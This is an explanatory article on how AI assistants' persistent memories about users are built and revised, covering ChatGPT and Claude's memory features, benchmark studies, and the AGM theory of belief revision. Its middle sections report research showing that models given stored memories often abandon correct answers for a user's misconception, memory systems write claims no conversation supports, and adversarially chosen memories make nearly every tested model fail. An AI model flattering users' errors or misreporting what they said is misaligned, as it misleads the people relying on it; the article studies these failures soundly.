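# Belief revision principles for AI assistants that keep persistent memories about users

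## How an AI assistant's memory of its user works

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude keep information about their users and draw on it in later conversations, sometimes months later. Both companies call this feature memory. Assistants need it because the language model that writes the answers retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Over time, the assistant accumulates claims about the user. Some are true, but others were never true, have gone out of date, or contradict each other. Since around 1980, philosophers and computer scientists in the field of belief revision have studied how a collection of claims like this should change when new information arrives.

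### The memory cycle

*FORGETMENOT*, an audit of five commercial assistants (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), points out that companies do not publish the details of their memory systems. Researchers publish more about their designs, most of which work in four steps.

The first step is extraction, in which a language model reads the conversation and writes out the claims worth keeping. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a design for secure agent memory, instructs the model to list the "durable claims", label each one by kind, and copy the user's exact words wherever the user asked the agent to remember something. Deciding what is durable takes judgment. "I'm vegetarian" qualifies and "I'm hungry" does not, but "I'm off dairy this week" is a borderline case. Mistakes in extraction affect every later step, and *Recalling Too Well* (2026) traces the extra sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of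 accuracy) of assistants with memory mainly to extraction.

The assistant then stores the claims in a list, a database or a set of files, usually as short sentences, with or without labels. *EvoMemState* (2026), another research design, attaches a type, a scope, a time, a source and a degree of confidence to each claim.

The third step is retrieval. A store soon holds far more than any one answer needs, so when a new message arrives, software picks out a few entries, often by measuring how similar their text is to the message. ChatGPT does not search the whole history for every response. According to the company's FAQ, as cited in a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, a memory is kept "top of mind" by how recent it is and how often the user talks about the topic.

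Finally, the software places the chosen entries in the prompt, the full text the model receives before it answers. For example, the prompt template in *PreCoMem* (2026), a system for long-running dialogue, has slots for the user's new message, the last few turns of the conversation, a ranked list of "beliefs about the user" and, optionally, excerpts from the old dialogues behind those beliefs.

Notes about a user change the text that the model reads but not its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds to any text. In *How to edit Claude's memory*, Bonifacic (2026) describes Claude's memory as context for future prompts. Two users can ask the same model the same question and get different answers because the model reads different notes with each question. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, uses the term nonparametric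 memory for information stored outside the weights. People can usually read and update this information, but its usefulness is limited by how well it is built and searched. Information can also be stored in the weights, but updating it there requires further training, which *MemSifter* (2026) identifies as the obstacle to using that method in real time.

OpenAI may use a personal account's chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on. This process is separate from how ChatGPT recalls what a user wrote in earlier chats.

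Theories of belief revision are about collections of sentences, so they are convenient to apply to an assistant's memory, which is literally a collection of sentences.

### ChatGPT and Claude in late 2026

OpenAI has had three versions of its memory system. The first, from April 2024, was a list of saved memories. The model added entries during the conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the current version, compares the first to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

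An assistant can also save a memory without being asked. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 saved entries from ChatGPT users who had obtained their own data under European privacy law and donated it. They searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% on its own initiative. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because a word search misses requests in unusual phrasing, but the search would have to have missed a great many requests to change the overall result.

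In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that writes an account of the user from many past chats. A detail can therefore enter memory even if no one flagged it at the time. OpenAI kept the saved list as well. On June 4, 2026, it began to roll out a version that relies mainly on dreaming. This version revises memories as time passes, so after a trip it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went. OpenAI reports better scores for this on its own tests.

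Users of the new version see a memory summary, which they can correct by typing into a box or highlighting a passage. They can also return to the old list. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that the summary may omit things ChatGPT can still use, and that the "Sources" list under an answer may not show every past chat, file or email that contributed to it. When the list was introduced in May, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) likewise described it as showing "some of the context". According to the help page, the option labelled "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a detail less often but leaves the original source in place. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe smaller changes since then. Since August, users have been able to change the memory setting of an existing project and open temporary chats that draw on memory without adding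 to it.

Anthropic has moved in roughly the opposite direction, from a single summary to a list of topics. Claude's older memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, is a summary of the user's chats that the system rewrites every 24 hours. *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (McNeal, 2026) reports that on August 25, 2026, Anthropic replaced it for most users with individual topics that Claude saves during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these as short files. The user can open, edit or delete each one in the settings, or tell Claude in a chat what to change, and the correction carries over to later conversations. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats, a separate feature with its own switch.

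A list of separate entries is easier to reason about than a synthesis because the user can point to the entry that is wrong. However, fixing that entry does not necessarily fix the others that depend on it.

In both products, a claim can remain in memory after the user deletes the conversation it came from. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory does not delete the chat. To remove a detail completely, a user has to delete both, along with any file or connected app that contains it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that Claude's entries also remain after the user deletes the chat they came from. Before the redesign, Claude's daily summary dropped material from deleted chats.

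Assistants also hold more information about users than users can see or delete. Jarin and colleagues created accounts for invented people, gave personal details to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Replika over about 3,800 sessions, and then questioned the assistants about those details. On average, the memory visible to the user contained about 20% less than the assistants turned out to hold, and all five still disclosed some details after a complete deletion. The audit ran in June and July 2026, before Claude's redesign and during ChatGPT's, so the exact figures may no longer apply to either.

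### Ana and the four kinds of claim

Ana, an invented user, tells her assistant over a few weeks that she is vegetarian, that she is allergic to penicillin, and that antibiotics cure colds. The assistant saves all three claims. It also infers and saves a fourth, that Ana should avoid amoxicillin, because amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. Months later, she uploads a letter from her clinic reporting a negative result on an allergy test.

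| Claim | Kind | What it rests on | What could show it to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is vegetarian | Preference | Ana's word | Little except Ana herself |
| Ana is allergic to penicillin | Personal fact about which she can be mistaken | Ana's word | A medical test |
| Antibiotics cure colds | Claim about the world | Ana's word | Any medical reference: viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act on bacteria |
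| Ana should avoid amoxicillin | Inference by the assistant | The allergy claim, plus the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin | Whatever undermines the allergy claim |

Whether the allergy would be saved depends on the product. Claude saves nothing about health unless the user switches on a setting for sensitive topics. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT FAQs* states that ChatGPT's training discourages it from remembering health details unless the user explicitly asks. However, Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of their participants. Ana has given permission for her allergy to be saved.

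The first three claims are *user-asserted*, meaning they are supported only by the user's word. The amoxicillin warning is a *derived* claim, one that the assistant inferred or summarised from other claims. The clinic's letter supplies a *verified* claim, one with support independent of Ana's word. Verified claims can still be wrong, since clinics make mistakes and patients upload the wrong file.

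Existing designs make some of these distinctions. *SAFE-Mem* sorts claims by who must comply with them. An agent must follow a person's preferences when it makes choices for them, and its answers about that person must agree with attributes such as "Alex lives in Berlin". Nobody has to comply with a description of the world. Ana's allergy would presumably count as an attribute, like her home town, although she is much more likely to be wrong about the allergy.

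*EvoMemState* separates what is true of the user from what is true of the world, because "Evidence does not become less true because the user prefers otherwise". With this separation, a store can hold "Ana believes that antibiotics cure colds", which is true and occasionally useful, without holding "antibiotics cure colds". If the extraction step drops the words "Ana believes that", the store will contain a false medical claim.

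### Beliefs and what can happen to them

Here, a *belief* is a claim that the assistant treats as true when it writes an answer. The word implies nothing about whether the assistant has an inner life. Three basic operations change its beliefs.

*Expansion* adds a claim without removing any. For example, if Ana mentions that she is vegetarian and the store contains nothing about her diet, the assistant records that she is vegetarian.

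*Contraction* means ceasing to believe a claim without coming to believe its opposite. Suppose Ana says she does not know where the story of her penicillin allergy came from and is no longer sure of it. An assistant that accepts her doubt stops believing she is allergic. Replacing that belief with "Ana is not allergic" would be dangerous, because nobody has shown that.

*Revision* adds a claim to the store and removes whatever is needed to keep the store consistent. The clinic's letter calls for a revision involving three sentences: Ana is allergic to penicillin; Ana's test was negative; and a negative test means no allergy. Any two of them can be true together, but all three cannot. Logic requires removing at least one but doesn't determine which. Ana may have been wrong, the letter may belong to another patient, or the test may miss some allergies. The store needs rules beyond consistency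 to choose among these possibilities.

Real systems contain rough versions of such principles. When beliefs conflict, the one-line rule in the *PreCoMem* template is to prefer the most recent or highest-ranked one, where rank reflects strength of support. Recency gives the right answer when the letter has just been uploaded. But suppose that a month later Ana writes, out of habit, "as I'm allergic to penicillin, what else could I take?" Her remark is now the most recent item, but the letter is still better supported, so the rule doesn't settle which to prefer.

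OpenAI's first design had a milder version of this problem. In an FAQ quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*, the company explained that saved memories could contradict one another, and gave the example of "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". These two sentences are logically consistent. They conflict only for a reader who knows that a sprained ankle disrupts training, so a program that looked for literal contradictions would have missed the problem.

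### What a claim loses in storage

The more basic difficulty underlying these is that a stored claim comes back in later conversations without the circumstances in which someone made it. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes how its reporter once asked ChatGPT for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and the chatbot then remembered that the reporter did not care for lentils. That may be right, but a single request does not establish it, since the reporter could have eaten lentils all week. In a later conversation, the assistant cannot tell from the stored version whether the request reflected a standing dislike or a passing wish.

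*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) measured this loss in two agents with persistent memory, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the proposals that reached the memory store without the user ever having accepted them, 86 to 100% were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user. When a proposal applied only within a certain scope, OpenJarvis preserved the restriction in 4 to 11% of the stored cases. Hermes kept the outdated value after a revision in 27 to 47% of cases. The study covered only these two agents, and ChatGPT or Claude may do better or worse. Still, one would expect any process that reduces a conversation to short declarative sentences to keep the content of claims but lose their status and conditions, as happened here.

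Ana's store contains "User is vegetarian", "User is allergic to penicillin" and "User should avoid amoxicillin", all in the same form. When these entries appear in a prompt six months later, the model has no information showing that Ana is the authority on the first, that she was repeating something she had heard when she gave the second, or that no person asserted the third.

The obvious remedy is to store *provenance*, the record of where a claim came from and what the assistant derived it from. In *Eywa* (2026), a memory design with that aim, the system saves the conversational evidence before it derives any beliefs, and keeps each belief linked to its evidence. Formal theory is less helpful. Its predominant framework is the AGM model, which *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, observes does not distinguish a belief that someone supplied from one that follows from other beliefs.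 A store built strictly on that model would hold both Ana's allergy and the amoxicillin warning, with no record that the warning was there only because of the allergy.

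## Turning a conversation into stored claims

Suppose Ana said on 3 March that antibiotics cure colds, and the assistant replied that they do nothing for a cold. The extraction step can save this exchange as "antibiotics cure colds", which is bare storage, or as "on 3 March Ana said that antibiotics cure colds; the assistant disagreed", which is attributed storage.

The attributed entry "Ana believes that antibiotics cure colds" is true even though the bare claim "antibiotics cure colds" is false. A store can hold the attributed entry alongside "antibiotics do not cure colds" without contradiction, but if it held the bare claim instead, it would have to drop one of the two.

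Attributed entries also stay true for longer. If Ana changes her mind in June, "Ana believes that antibiotics cure colds" becomes false, but "Ana said on 3 March that antibiotics cure colds" remains true. An attributed entry is wrong only if the extraction step misreported the conversation. However, it doesn't establish whether the user's claim is true, so an assistant answering a question about colds needs separate rules about when to accept a user's word. Attribution adds little to "Ana is vegetarian", because Ana is the authority on her own diet.

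Labeling a claim with its source affects how models answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested prompts in which a claim attributed to an apparently reliable source contradicted the user's stated belief, and the models more often sided with the source. This is a reason to record that the letter about Ana's allergy test came from a clinic.

### What MIST measured

The most detailed evidence on what extraction does to a mistaken belief comes from MIST (Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests), the benchmark in *Recalling Too Well*. It starts from 598 multiple-choice questions: 198 on graduate-level science, 200 on medicine and 200 on everyday moral dilemmas. For each question, a language model invented a misconception that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer. For example, a person who thinks adenine pairs with uracil in all nucleic acids will get a question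 about DNA wrong, because adenine pairs with thymine in DNA.

Two copies of a language model then acted out a short chat, one as the user with the misconception and the other as the assistant. In the main version, the assistant was instructed to correct the user kindly and never to endorse the mistake, so the chats normally contain both the error and its correction. The researchers fed each chat to three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They then asked a model the original question in a fresh prompt that included whatever memories the system returned. For comparison, they also asked the question with no context and with the whole chat pasted in front of it.

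The definition of sycophancy is narrow. Take the questions that the model answers correctly with no context. The sycophancy rate is the share of these on which it switches to the specific wrong option that the user's misconception supports:

$$\text{sycophancy} = P(y_i = b_i \mid y_i^0 = c_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, $y_i^0$ is its answer with no context, $c_i$ is the correct option, and $b_i$ is the option the misconception leads to. Switching to any other wrong option does not count, and neither does a flattering tone.

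The table gives the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The first two columns come from the main version, and the other three from variants of the moral chats.

| Given to the model before the question | Science and medicine | Moral | Moral, assistant agrees with the user | Moral, assistant firmly disagrees | Moral, assistant disagrees and user admits the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chat | 1.1% | 5.7% | 15.5% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
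| Mem0 memories | 3.5% | 41.2% | 43.7% | 42.1% | 6.9% |
| MemOS memories | 2.6% | 34.3% | 43.7% | 31.0% | 5.8% |
| Zep memories | 3.7% | 18.1% | 24.8% | 15.7% | 6.3% |

The effect is very large on moral questions, where accuracy fell from 94.8% with no context to 55.7% with Mem0. Guessing would give 50%. The effect is small on science and medicine questions. Asking those questions again with no context produced a rate of 1.3%, so the whole chat added nothing measurable and the memories added about two percentage points. Memory made no difference on a separate set of mathematics questions. The researchers suggest that sycophancy is strongest where questions are ambiguous and the model is less confident.

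Because of that ambiguity, a model that gives the "sycophantic" answer to an individual item may just be respecting the user's values. In one of the moral items, a bully demands everyone's lunch money. The "correct" answer is to stand up to him and the "sycophantic" one is to leave the room, which may be reasonable advice for a user who dislikes confrontation. But respect for the user's values doesn't explain the first row of the table. The pasted chat moved GPT-5.2 far less often than a memory averaging under 50 words did, even though the chat contained the same user stating the same view at greater length.

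The pattern held for the other four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax 2.5. With Mem0, their sycophancy rates on moral questions ranged from 40.2% (Sonnet) to 69.8% (Kimi), compared with 1.6% and 16.2% when the same two models had the whole chat. Results on science questions were less uniform. MiniMax was slightly less sycophantic with MemOS (4.9%) than with the whole chat (5.7%), but the difference is within the noise.

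All of the chats are synthetic. Human raters judged 90% of the science chats and 76% of the moral ones at least partly realistic, compared with 94% of a sample of real chats.

### What extraction drops

The variants in the last three columns help explain the effect. Mem0, which extracts mainly from what the user says, had almost the same rate whether the assistant agreed with the user or firmly disagreed. Zep's rate fell by about nine points when the assistant disagreed, probably because Zep also stores some of what the assistant says. When the user admitted the mistake, the rates fell sharply in all three systems, from 42.1% to 6.9% for Mem0. The admission is in the user's turn, so even a system that ignores the assistant picks it up.

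This means correcting Ana on 3 March may add nothing to the store unless she replies with something like "oh, I didn't know that". If she says nothing or changes the subject, her claim is stored without the correction.

Many of Mem0's entries began with "User believes", which is half of the attributed form, but models still followed the belief. One question asked which lifestyle factors do not confound health comparisons between vegetarians and meat-eaters. Mem0's entry recorded the user's belief that smoking habits were similar across the dietary groups, and the model switched to the wrong answer. A summary of the same chat also included the assistant's reply that smoking often differs between the groups, and the model given that summary kept the right answer. This is one hand-picked pair, but it is consistent with the missing correction being the cause.

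Memory can also correct a model's mistakes. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 on questions it had initially got wrong, giving it memories of chats in which the user held the right view and the assistant agreed. It switched to the right answer in about 87% of the moral cases with Mem0 or MemOS, and in 38 to 43% of the science cases across the three memory systems. The moral figure is based on few questions, since GPT-5.2 initially got only about ten of the 200 wrong. Still, the model seems to follow stored claims whether or not they are true, so their accuracy affects whether memory corrects or misleads it.

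*Recalling Too Well* attributes most of the added sycophancy to extraction, but in its breakdown, the prompt wording used to present memories also accounts for a good part of the increase. Replacing the chat with extracted memories multiplied the sycophancy rate by 2.38 on science questions and 1.55 on moral questions. Replacing the chat's prompt wording with the wording used for memories multiplied it by 1.84 and 1.31, respectively. Brevity does not seem to be the cause, because summaries of the whole conversation produced lower rates than extracted memories at every length tested.

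They then tried three changes to Mem0. The first added a warning to the prompt that memories may reflect opinions or misconceptions. The second made Mem0 process the assistant's turns as well as the user's. The third replaced extraction with a prose summary of the chat. The last column shows accuracy on a separate test of recall over long dialogues, to check whether the memory remained useful.

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral | Recall accuracy |
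|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's turns included | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary instead of extraction | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The two changes that kept the assistant's side of the chat worked better than the warning, without reducing recall, but neither is ready for use. To get Mem0 to read the assistant's turns, *Recalling Too Well* relabelled them as the user's, which produced entries such as "User holds conflicting views". In Ana's case, the store would record that she both believes and doubts that antibiotics cure colds, though she never doubted it. The summaries name the right speakers, but nothing reconciles an old summary with a new one, so contradictions would pile up over months of use. An extraction step that keeps both positions and assigns each to the right speaker would amount to attributed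 storage. The paper calls this the more promising direction but did not test it.

### Where other studies disagree

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *MemSyco-Bench* that the whole conversation does not protect a model in the way that MIST suggests. They ran seven memory systems with two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on five tasks. Three tasks require the model to set a memory aside because the question is factual, a remembered preference does not apply to the request, or verified evidence conflicts with what the user likes. The other two require it to choose the user's current preference over an outdated one, and to personalise advice.

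On the factual questions, DeepSeek was right 74% of the time with no memory and 56 to 63% of the time with the memory systems, which also raised its sycophancy rate from 19% to between 32 and 43%. These results agree with MIST, but giving the model the full dialogue was almost as harmful, lowering accuracy to 62% and raising sycophancy to 33%.

The most likely explanation is the content of the dialogues. In MIST, the assistant argues with the user. Xiang and colleagues' procedure inserts the misleading cue as an ordinary experience or habit, and has no step where the assistant rebuts it. If that is the reason, a full transcript helps only when it contains a correction. MIST's own results fit this explanation, since the rate with the whole chat was 15.5% when the assistant had agreed with the user and 5.3% when it had firmly disagreed. The models also differ, and Qwen3-8B is small, so this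 comparison can't settle the question.

Researchers also disagree about whether the fault lies in what the system stores or in how the model uses it. With Mem0 and two other systems, A-Mem and LightMem, Xiang and colleagues found that 61 to 62% of Qwen's errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used only memories that were accurate and relevant to the question. Accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. In the paper's example, the fact that a user is a cardiologist should affect the vocabulary of an explanation but not which treatment the patient's test results support.

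Ning and colleagues took their questions from benchmarks designed to provoke this failure, so the drop on ordinary questions is presumably smaller. But their result rules out extraction as the only cause. It also limits what attributed storage can achieve, because "Ana said that antibiotics cure colds" is an accurate and relevant memory that a model could still give too much weight.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) skipped extraction and gave 18 models ready-made lists of 4 to 16 memories, then asked questions that call for an objective answer. The median failure rate on the 200 sycophancy samples was about 97%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 59%, which was still far above any rate it showed in MIST.

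These numbers don't measure how often assistants fail in daily use, because a search program repeatedly modified the memories and questions, favouring versions that made a set of target models fail. The researchers then checked the top-ranked samples against three further models. They also counted a sample as failed if even one of three answers was bad. Pulipaka and colleagues write that the sycophancy scenarios approximate the risk in deployment, which is hard to reconcile with a search for failures. The results do show that deliberately chosen memories can make nearly every tested model fail. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the questions alone were not responsible.

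*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to real use. For two weeks, 38 students sent their ordinary queries to a study chatbot, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, which had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile condensed from that history.

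| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The first three models fit MIST's pattern, in which condensed memories do more harm than the raw conversation. For Llama, the raw conversation does more harm. Some of Llama's increase has nothing to do with the user, because padding the prompt with unrelated synthetic chats raised its rate by 15 points.

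The comparison between histories and profiles is also confounded, because only the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more influence than the information about the user. The students also hadn't said anything false about these conflicts, so the extra agreement here is general indulgence, while MIST measures the adoption of a specific error. GPT 5.1's result suggests that the increase is avoidable, at least for this kind of advice.

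The studies agree more closely that blanket remedies have drawbacks. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek to use memory only when appropriate, which helped when memory conflicted with evidence but lowered its score on personalised advice by 13 to 21 points. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered the average score in every setup they tried. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model only memories whose text was very similar to the question. At the strictest setting, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Labels on individual entries make it possible to treat Ana's diet differently from her opinion about colds, which a general instruction to distrust memory does not.

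### Whose turns to store

MIST makes a case for storing what the assistant said, but there is also a case against it. In *Claude Memory* (September 2025), Willison reported a finding by Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers AI products, that ChatGPT's record of recent conversations, as it was before the June 2026 redesign, contained only the user's messages. This reassured Willison, a programmer, who had worried that memory would carry a model's mistakes into new chats. When a model gets stuck on a bug, he starts a new chat to get rid of the bad context.

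Research on long conversations supports him. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on later messages from real multi-turn chats, with and without the assistant's earlier replies. In one example, a user asks for code that uses one method of analysis, then later asks for a different method. When the model can see its earlier reply, it carries a setting from the first method into the second and introduces a bug. Without that reply, it writes correct code. Across all the chats, removing the assistant's replies lowered answer quality modestly and left relevance about the same.

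*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the harm as an inequality:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < p(\text{correct} \mid U_t)$$

When a user explains a task bit by bit, the assistant is, on average, more likely to answer correctly if it sees only the user's messages than if it also sees its own earlier replies. The assistant guesses at the missing parts, and its early guesses keep influencing its answers after the user has supplied the facts.

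In MIST, including the assistant's turns had the opposite effect. The two results are compatible because a user explaining a task knows what they want and the assistant is guessing, whereas in MIST's chats the user is mistaken and the assistant has the right answer. Storing only the user's turns keeps both the assistant's errors and its corrections out of memory. Nothing the assistant said about Ana's diet is worth keeping, but its reply about colds is the only accurate statement in the conversation on that subject.

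A single rule about whose turns to store will be wrong for some claims. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the best compromise was to keep the user's messages and replace each assistant reply with a one-sentence summary. This often led to better answers than keeping the full transcript. Their experiments used single conversations, so applying the result to memory that lasts for months is an extrapolation. But *Recalling Too Well* reached a similar result across sessions, with summaries that included both speakers.

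If the store does keep the assistant's words, it should mark them as the assistant's. Otherwise, a later prompt could present the amoxicillin warning as something Ana reported. An assistant that treats its own output as new evidence can also make an error worse over repeated cycles.

### Summaries that join true facts into a false one

A summary can make a claim that the conversation doesn't support, even when each fact in it comes from the conversation. Liu and Zhao (2026) studied this problem in *Memory Is a Derivation* with an auditing method called DerivAudit, which breaks each memory into the claims it depends on and counts the memory as supported only if the history supports all of them. In one of their examples, the memory "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence that the user moved to Boston, that they had a new job, and that the job was the reason for the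 move.

In one real case, the conversation showed that a woman named Sharon Brown hoped to found a sports academy and, separately, that she had a supportive social network. The memory system wrote that she was actively building the academy with her network's support. This stored claim presented her hope as work already under way and her network's general support as support for the academy.

If "Ana is allergic to penicillin" and "Ana says antibiotics cure colds" are both stored, a summary could easily include the claim that Ana can't treat her colds because of her allergy, which she never said. Adding "Ana said" to that claim would make the error worse, because the entry would then also misreport her.

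One could try to catch such entries by checking them against the messages they cite. Liu and Zhao did this for 400 memories that two systems had written from long dialogues. The cited messages did not sufficiently support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51% in the other. In about 60% of those cases, the support existed elsewhere in the earlier conversation, but the system had not cited it. After this wider search, 17 to 21% of all the memories remained unsupported. A link to a single message is therefore weak provenance, because it can make a good memory look unfounded and does not reveal when a memory says more than its sources do. Language models assigned most of the labels, but human reviewers agreed with 96% of the sample they checked.

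Automatic checking before storage did not solve the problem. Liu and Zhao had three models decide which memories to admit, and the models admitted 59 to 89% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and the method. The models seem to be misled when the separate facts that an unsupported memory combines appear in the history. In a controlled test, one of the models, Qwen3-30B, accepted 65 to 88% of unsupported combinations when the history contained the separate facts, but at most about 10% when irrelevant text of the same length replaced those facts.

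More demanding checks caused the opposite error. When Liu and Zhao asked the models to confirm four additional true statements, one model's acceptance of valid memories dropped from 93.3% to 2.6%. Such rejections matter because removing a memory raised the failure rate by 93 to 99 points on questions that depended on it. Supplying a distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 points on questions that the distortion affected.

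## The AGM rules for adding and removing beliefs

Even if the assistant has correctly stored everything Ana said, it must give up some of its beliefs about her once she uploads the clinic's letter. The standard theory of such changes was introduced in *On the logic of theory change* (1985) and is called AGM after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who wrote the paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes. A legislator who repeals a rule has a problem similar to the assistant's, because the repealed rule may still follow from the ones that remain.

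The AGM model represents beliefs as sentences. $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$ denotes everything that follows logically from a set of sentences $A$. A *belief set* $K$ contains all its logical consequences, so $K = \mathrm{Cn}(K)$. An assistant that believes Ana is allergic to penicillin, and that people with this allergy should avoid amoxicillin, therefore counts as believing that Ana should avoid amoxicillin, even if it has never drawn the conclusion. No real agent draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a belief set as what someone is committed to believing, which is more than they actually believe.

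Expansion by a claim $p$ is defined as $K + p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{p\})$. Revision, written $K \ast p$, and contraction, written $K \div p$, have no single definition, because there is usually more than one way to restore consistency or to stop believing something. The AGM model therefore sets conditions, called postulates, that any rational revision or contraction should meet.

### The eight postulates for revision

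In the table, the assistant has accepted the letter's result, so it revises by "Ana is not allergic to penicillin". Whether it should accept a new claim is a separate question, because the Success postulate requires every revision to include the new claim.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K \ast p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \ast p)$ | The revised beliefs include all their consequences | If the assistant believes that Ana is vegetarian and that vegetarians don't eat ham, it believes that she doesn't eat ham |
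| Success | $p \in K \ast p$ | The agent believes the new claim | The assistant now believes that Ana is not allergic |
| Inclusion | $K \ast p \subseteq K + p$ | The agent believes nothing beyond its old beliefs, the new claim and what follows from them | When Ana mentions that she is lactose intolerant, the assistant does not conclude that she is vegan |
| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K \ast p = K + p$ | If the new claim contradicts nothing, the agent adds it and drops nothing | Learning about the lactose intolerance costs the assistant none of its other beliefs |
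| Consistency | $K \ast p$ is consistent if $p$ is consistent | Unless the new claim contradicts itself, the agent ends up without contradictions | The assistant does not believe both that Ana is allergic and that she isn't |
| Extensionality | If $p \leftrightarrow q \in \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $K \ast p = K \ast q$ | Logically equivalent claims have the same effect | "Ana eats neither meat nor fish" changes the same beliefs as "Ana doesn't eat fish and doesn't eat meat" |
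| Superexpansion | $K \ast (p \wedge q) \subseteq (K \ast p) + q$ | Learning $p$ and $q$ together yields no belief that the agent would lack after revising by $p$ and then adding $q$ | If the letter also reports a latex allergy, reading both results at once gives the assistant no extra beliefs |
| Subexpansion | If $\neg q \notin K \ast p$, then $(K \ast p) + q \subseteq K \ast (p \wedge q)$ | If $q$ is compatible with the beliefs revised by $p$, learning both together loses nothing that the two steps would keep | If the latex result fits what the assistant believes after the penicillin result, reading both at once loses nothing either |

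Superexpansion and Subexpansion are the supplementary postulates. Together they mean that it shouldn't matter whether compatible news arrives all at once or in two steps. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) points out that they generalise Inclusion and Vacuity. If $p$ is a logical truth, such as "Ana is vegetarian or she isn't", and $K$ is consistent, then $K \ast p = K$, and the two formulas become Inclusion and Vacuity for $q$.

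The memory systems that Liu and Zhao audited violated the inclusion rule each time they combined separate facts into a claim that the conversation did not support.

However, Inclusion and Vacuity don't constrain the revision when the new claim contradicts an old one, as the clinic's letter does. Vacuity doesn't apply in that case, and Inclusion rules nothing out because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so $K + p$ contains every sentence in the language. An assistant could respond to the letter by forgetting everything it believed about Ana, including that she is vegetarian, and keeping only "Ana is not allergic to penicillin" and its consequences. If it did this at every contradiction and otherwise just added new claims, it would satisfy all eight postulates. The postulates therefore require the assistant to accept the new claim but don't determine how many of its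 old beliefs it keeps.

The AGM rules also leave no record of the change. As the *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* observes, the agent in the AGM model never receives information about its own beliefs. After the revision, the belief set does not contain "I used to think Ana was allergic", which an assistant would need in order to explain why its advice had changed.

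### Giving up a belief

How much survives depends on contraction. Levi showed how to build revision out of it:

$$K \ast p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To accept that Ana is not allergic, the assistant first stops believing that she is, which leaves it with no opinion, and then adds the new claim. The Harper identity, after William Harper, goes in the other direction:

$$K \div p = K \cap (K \ast \neg p)$$

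To stop believing that Ana is allergic without concluding that she isn't, the assistant keeps only the current beliefs it would still hold if it learned that she was not allergic.

Alchourrón and colleagues' main contribution was a method for contraction called *partial meet contraction*. Let $a$ stand for "Ana is allergic to penicillin" and $c$ for "Ana should avoid amoxicillin". The assistant believes $a$ and the rule $a \to c$. A pharmacist then doubts that Ana needs to avoid amoxicillin, but doesn't say it is safe. To give up $c$ in response, the assistant must do more than delete it, because $c$ still follows from $a$ and $a \to c$.

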